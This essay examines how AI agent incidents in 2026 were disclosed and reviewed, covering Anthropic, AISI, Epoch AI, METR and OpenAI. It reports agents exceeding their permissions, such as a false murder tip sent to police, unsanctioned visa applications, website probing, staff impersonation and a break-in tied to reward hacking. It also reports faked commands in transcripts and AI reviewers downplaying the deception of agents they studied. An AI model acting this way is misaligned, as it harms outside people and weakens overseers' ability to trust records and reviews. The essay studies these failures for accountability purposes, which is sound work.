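On October 9, Anthropic disclosed the false tip and other incidents, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Submitted Fake Murder Tip to Philadelphia Police During Test* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, a much older model than those in the break-ins, sent the tip.

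Of the 20 visa applications, one came in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). A practice environment that had failed to load apparently caused the applications in both months. If someone had noticed and investigated the first application, a near miss, Anthropic could probably have prevented the other 19. This would have required checking what the model had done, but not pooling cases between companies.

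### When the reviewer has an incident of its own

AISI had a similar failure between July 25 and 28 (Willison, 2026). The institute disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents in a routine cybersecurity test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Scientific American. One agent tried to get a software maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

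AISI's expertise in testing models did not prevent the incident, and general monitoring of network traffic revealed it. At OpenAI, too, an ordinary security tool raised the alert. Good monitoring may therefore matter more for detection than experience in evaluating AI. AISI also investigated its own failure, as the companies do.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes three incidents from October 2026 in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. Agents probed the group's site and impersonated staff during an alignment test, but they did not get any private data. The incidents are unusual because Trajectory Labs, which was involved in the test, also published an account.

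A report from the target and another from the tester can be more informative than either alone, because the target knows what reached its servers and the tester knows what instructions the agents had. Each can also correct the other's omissions. But both have reputations to protect, so neither is a neutral judge of whether the test was careless.

### Patterns that outsiders found

By early August, the blogger onyxdigital (2026) had counted seven disclosed incidents at four organisations and noticed that five involved tests by one contractor, Irregular, for three different AI developers. The fourth Anthropic incident, disclosed later, came from a test built by the same contractor as the first three.

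One developer could miss a pattern like this, and a central body should catch it. Yet the blogger found it within days by reading public statements, without investigating any of the cases. The count doesn't show that Irregular was worse than its competitors, because a contractor that runs most of the tests would have most of the incidents even if it were unusually careful. A body with legal powers could settle the question by asking every contractor how many tests it had run.

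Volunteers have also found agent activity by searching the public internet. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* includes an October case in which several companies' models tried to get past website restrictions during benchmark tests, though the volunteers could not establish that any succeeded. In another case, agents seemed to be searching historical newspapers, but the volunteers did not know which model the agents used or who operated them. Outsiders can detect some incidents without a developer's help, but they may have no one to question about the cause.

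### METR's disagreement with Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that covered, among other things, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix problems. In a review published in November, METR concluded that the report had understated the speedup.

METR had access to internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

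Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. METR's and Anthropic's views had moved closer together, but the order of events doesn't prove that METR changed the company's mind.

This disagreement is a good example of what a second reviewer can add, but it is hard for anyone else to judge because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that evidence could help other developers speed up. The August report was also a forecast and an assessment of risk, which may be easier to disagree about than what an agent did on a particular day.

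Anthropic has also corrected itself without a formal outside review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company discovered 133 million conversations with contractors had taken place with those filters off, and changed its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low. A tip from outside the company revealed another failure on the same platforms in April. The February report had not considered those platforms, and an outside reviewer who checked only its reasoning might have overlooked them too.

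METR now has more varied experience reviewing AI failures than most government bodies. Its *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens of incidents at the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Its president, Chris Painter, told a US Senate subcommittee about patterns across the industry (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

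METR has this role because companies invited it, not because a law assigned it. They presumably already thought well of METR, which makes this a form of selective referral. Even if its reviews are excellent, we can't tell from them whether reviewing more cases made them so. METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents and let independent researchers, not only METR, investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

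### Why companies have not shared more

The AI Incident Database was created to give the industry a shared record of its failures. Its founder, Sean McGregor, began work on it in 2018 and hoped that companies and governments would build their own collections and share them. He concedes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) that this has not happened as he had hoped.

McGregor's main explanation is legal liability, which Hoefer also worried about with candid reports. The risk became more obvious in March 2026, when a jury ordered Meta and Google to pay damages in a social media addiction trial. About 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Companies do collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes, but they avoid calling them harms.

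Governments have long collected reports of security flaws, which most companies accept as being in everyone's interest. Collecting evidence of harm is more controversial because it can expose powerful companies to lawsuits. McGregor therefore advises governments to start with AI security incidents and broaden their collections later. He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability.

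His account draws on long experience, but he didn't test what would make companies share incidents. In the months after he published it in June 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and others published detailed accounts of serious incidents, so the fear of lawsuits doesn't prevent all disclosure. But Hugging Face had already made its break-in public, and OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers, which suggests that it was concerned about liability. Publishing a few major cases also doesn't show that companies would share all the minor ones.

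A new central body would probably have the same difficulty unless the law required companies to report or protected them when they did. The AI Incident Database can pool what others publish, but it can't examine the logs behind those accounts. Its entry on the AISI incident, for example, collects the institute's own report and several news stories. McGregor thinks the database's staff may have read more about AI harms than anyone else, but they mostly read other people's accounts. That should help them classify incidents and recognise patterns, but it gives them little practice at finding causes.

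### How AI differs from the fields with better evidence

No study compares concentrated with dispersed review of AI incidents. Evidence from surgery, mammography and other fields is therefore useful only to the extent that reviewing AI incidents resembles the work in those fields, and it differs in several important ways.

AI models change within months, so reviewers can't rely on the same knowledge for an entire career, as surgeons largely can with anatomy. Anthropic simulated one of its incidents and found that Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. A reviewer who expected the newer models to behave like Mythos 5 would have been wrong.

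However, some causes of failure outlast individual models. Four Anthropic models got onto the internet during the same contractor's tests, starting in January. OpenAI traces the Hugging Face break-in partly to reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. It compares this to an agent from about a decade ago that kept collecting the same targets in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. Lessons about faulty tests and badly designed incentives may stay useful to reviewers much longer than knowledge of a particular model.

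**Developers control most of the evidence.** METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30. A central agency that also had to ask developers for access might handle many cases and still see only what they chose to show it.

More evidence exists outside the companies than this suggests. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own log of over 17,000 events before it knew that OpenAI was involved. Legal powers could give investigators much of the rest, but a government could grant those powers to several bodies as easily as to one. The problem of access is therefore a reason to give investigators legal authority, but not necessarily to concentrate review in one body.

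**Causes are often uncertain.** AI agents usually write out their reasoning as they work, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends using this text to identify the causes of incidents. This reasoning can mislead investigators, as Anthropic found when it relied too heavily on what its models had written about being in a simulation. Agents can also tamper with the record. METR found faked commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although all the examples it found were small experiments. Anthropic searched its training data for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and could not identify a single root cause.

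Rerunning an incident in simulation can narrow down its causes. When Anthropic added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with it much less often, which is fairly direct evidence that the missing information mattered. Anthropic is cautious about its results because a simulation may differ from the original incident in ways that affect the model.

**AI tools can read far more than people can.** By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to an Axios story quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The NTSB takes on about ten new aviation cases a year for each full-time position. At that rate, reviewing 20,000 episodes in a year would take 2,000 people, although most episodes would presumably be minor. Hugging Face used AI to finish in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. AI could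 therefore do much of the reading that makes shared records useful.

METR's experience suggests that this is not yet safe to assume. It relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts, because people could not have read them all in the time available. One of these agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The AI reviewers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One played down a deceptive change to Hugging Face's code, and when METR asked another for a second look, it suggested that the first might have made the deception sound too worrying.

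GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR found no specific case of the model lying in its analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed one. Using a different model for the second review might expose some of these errors.
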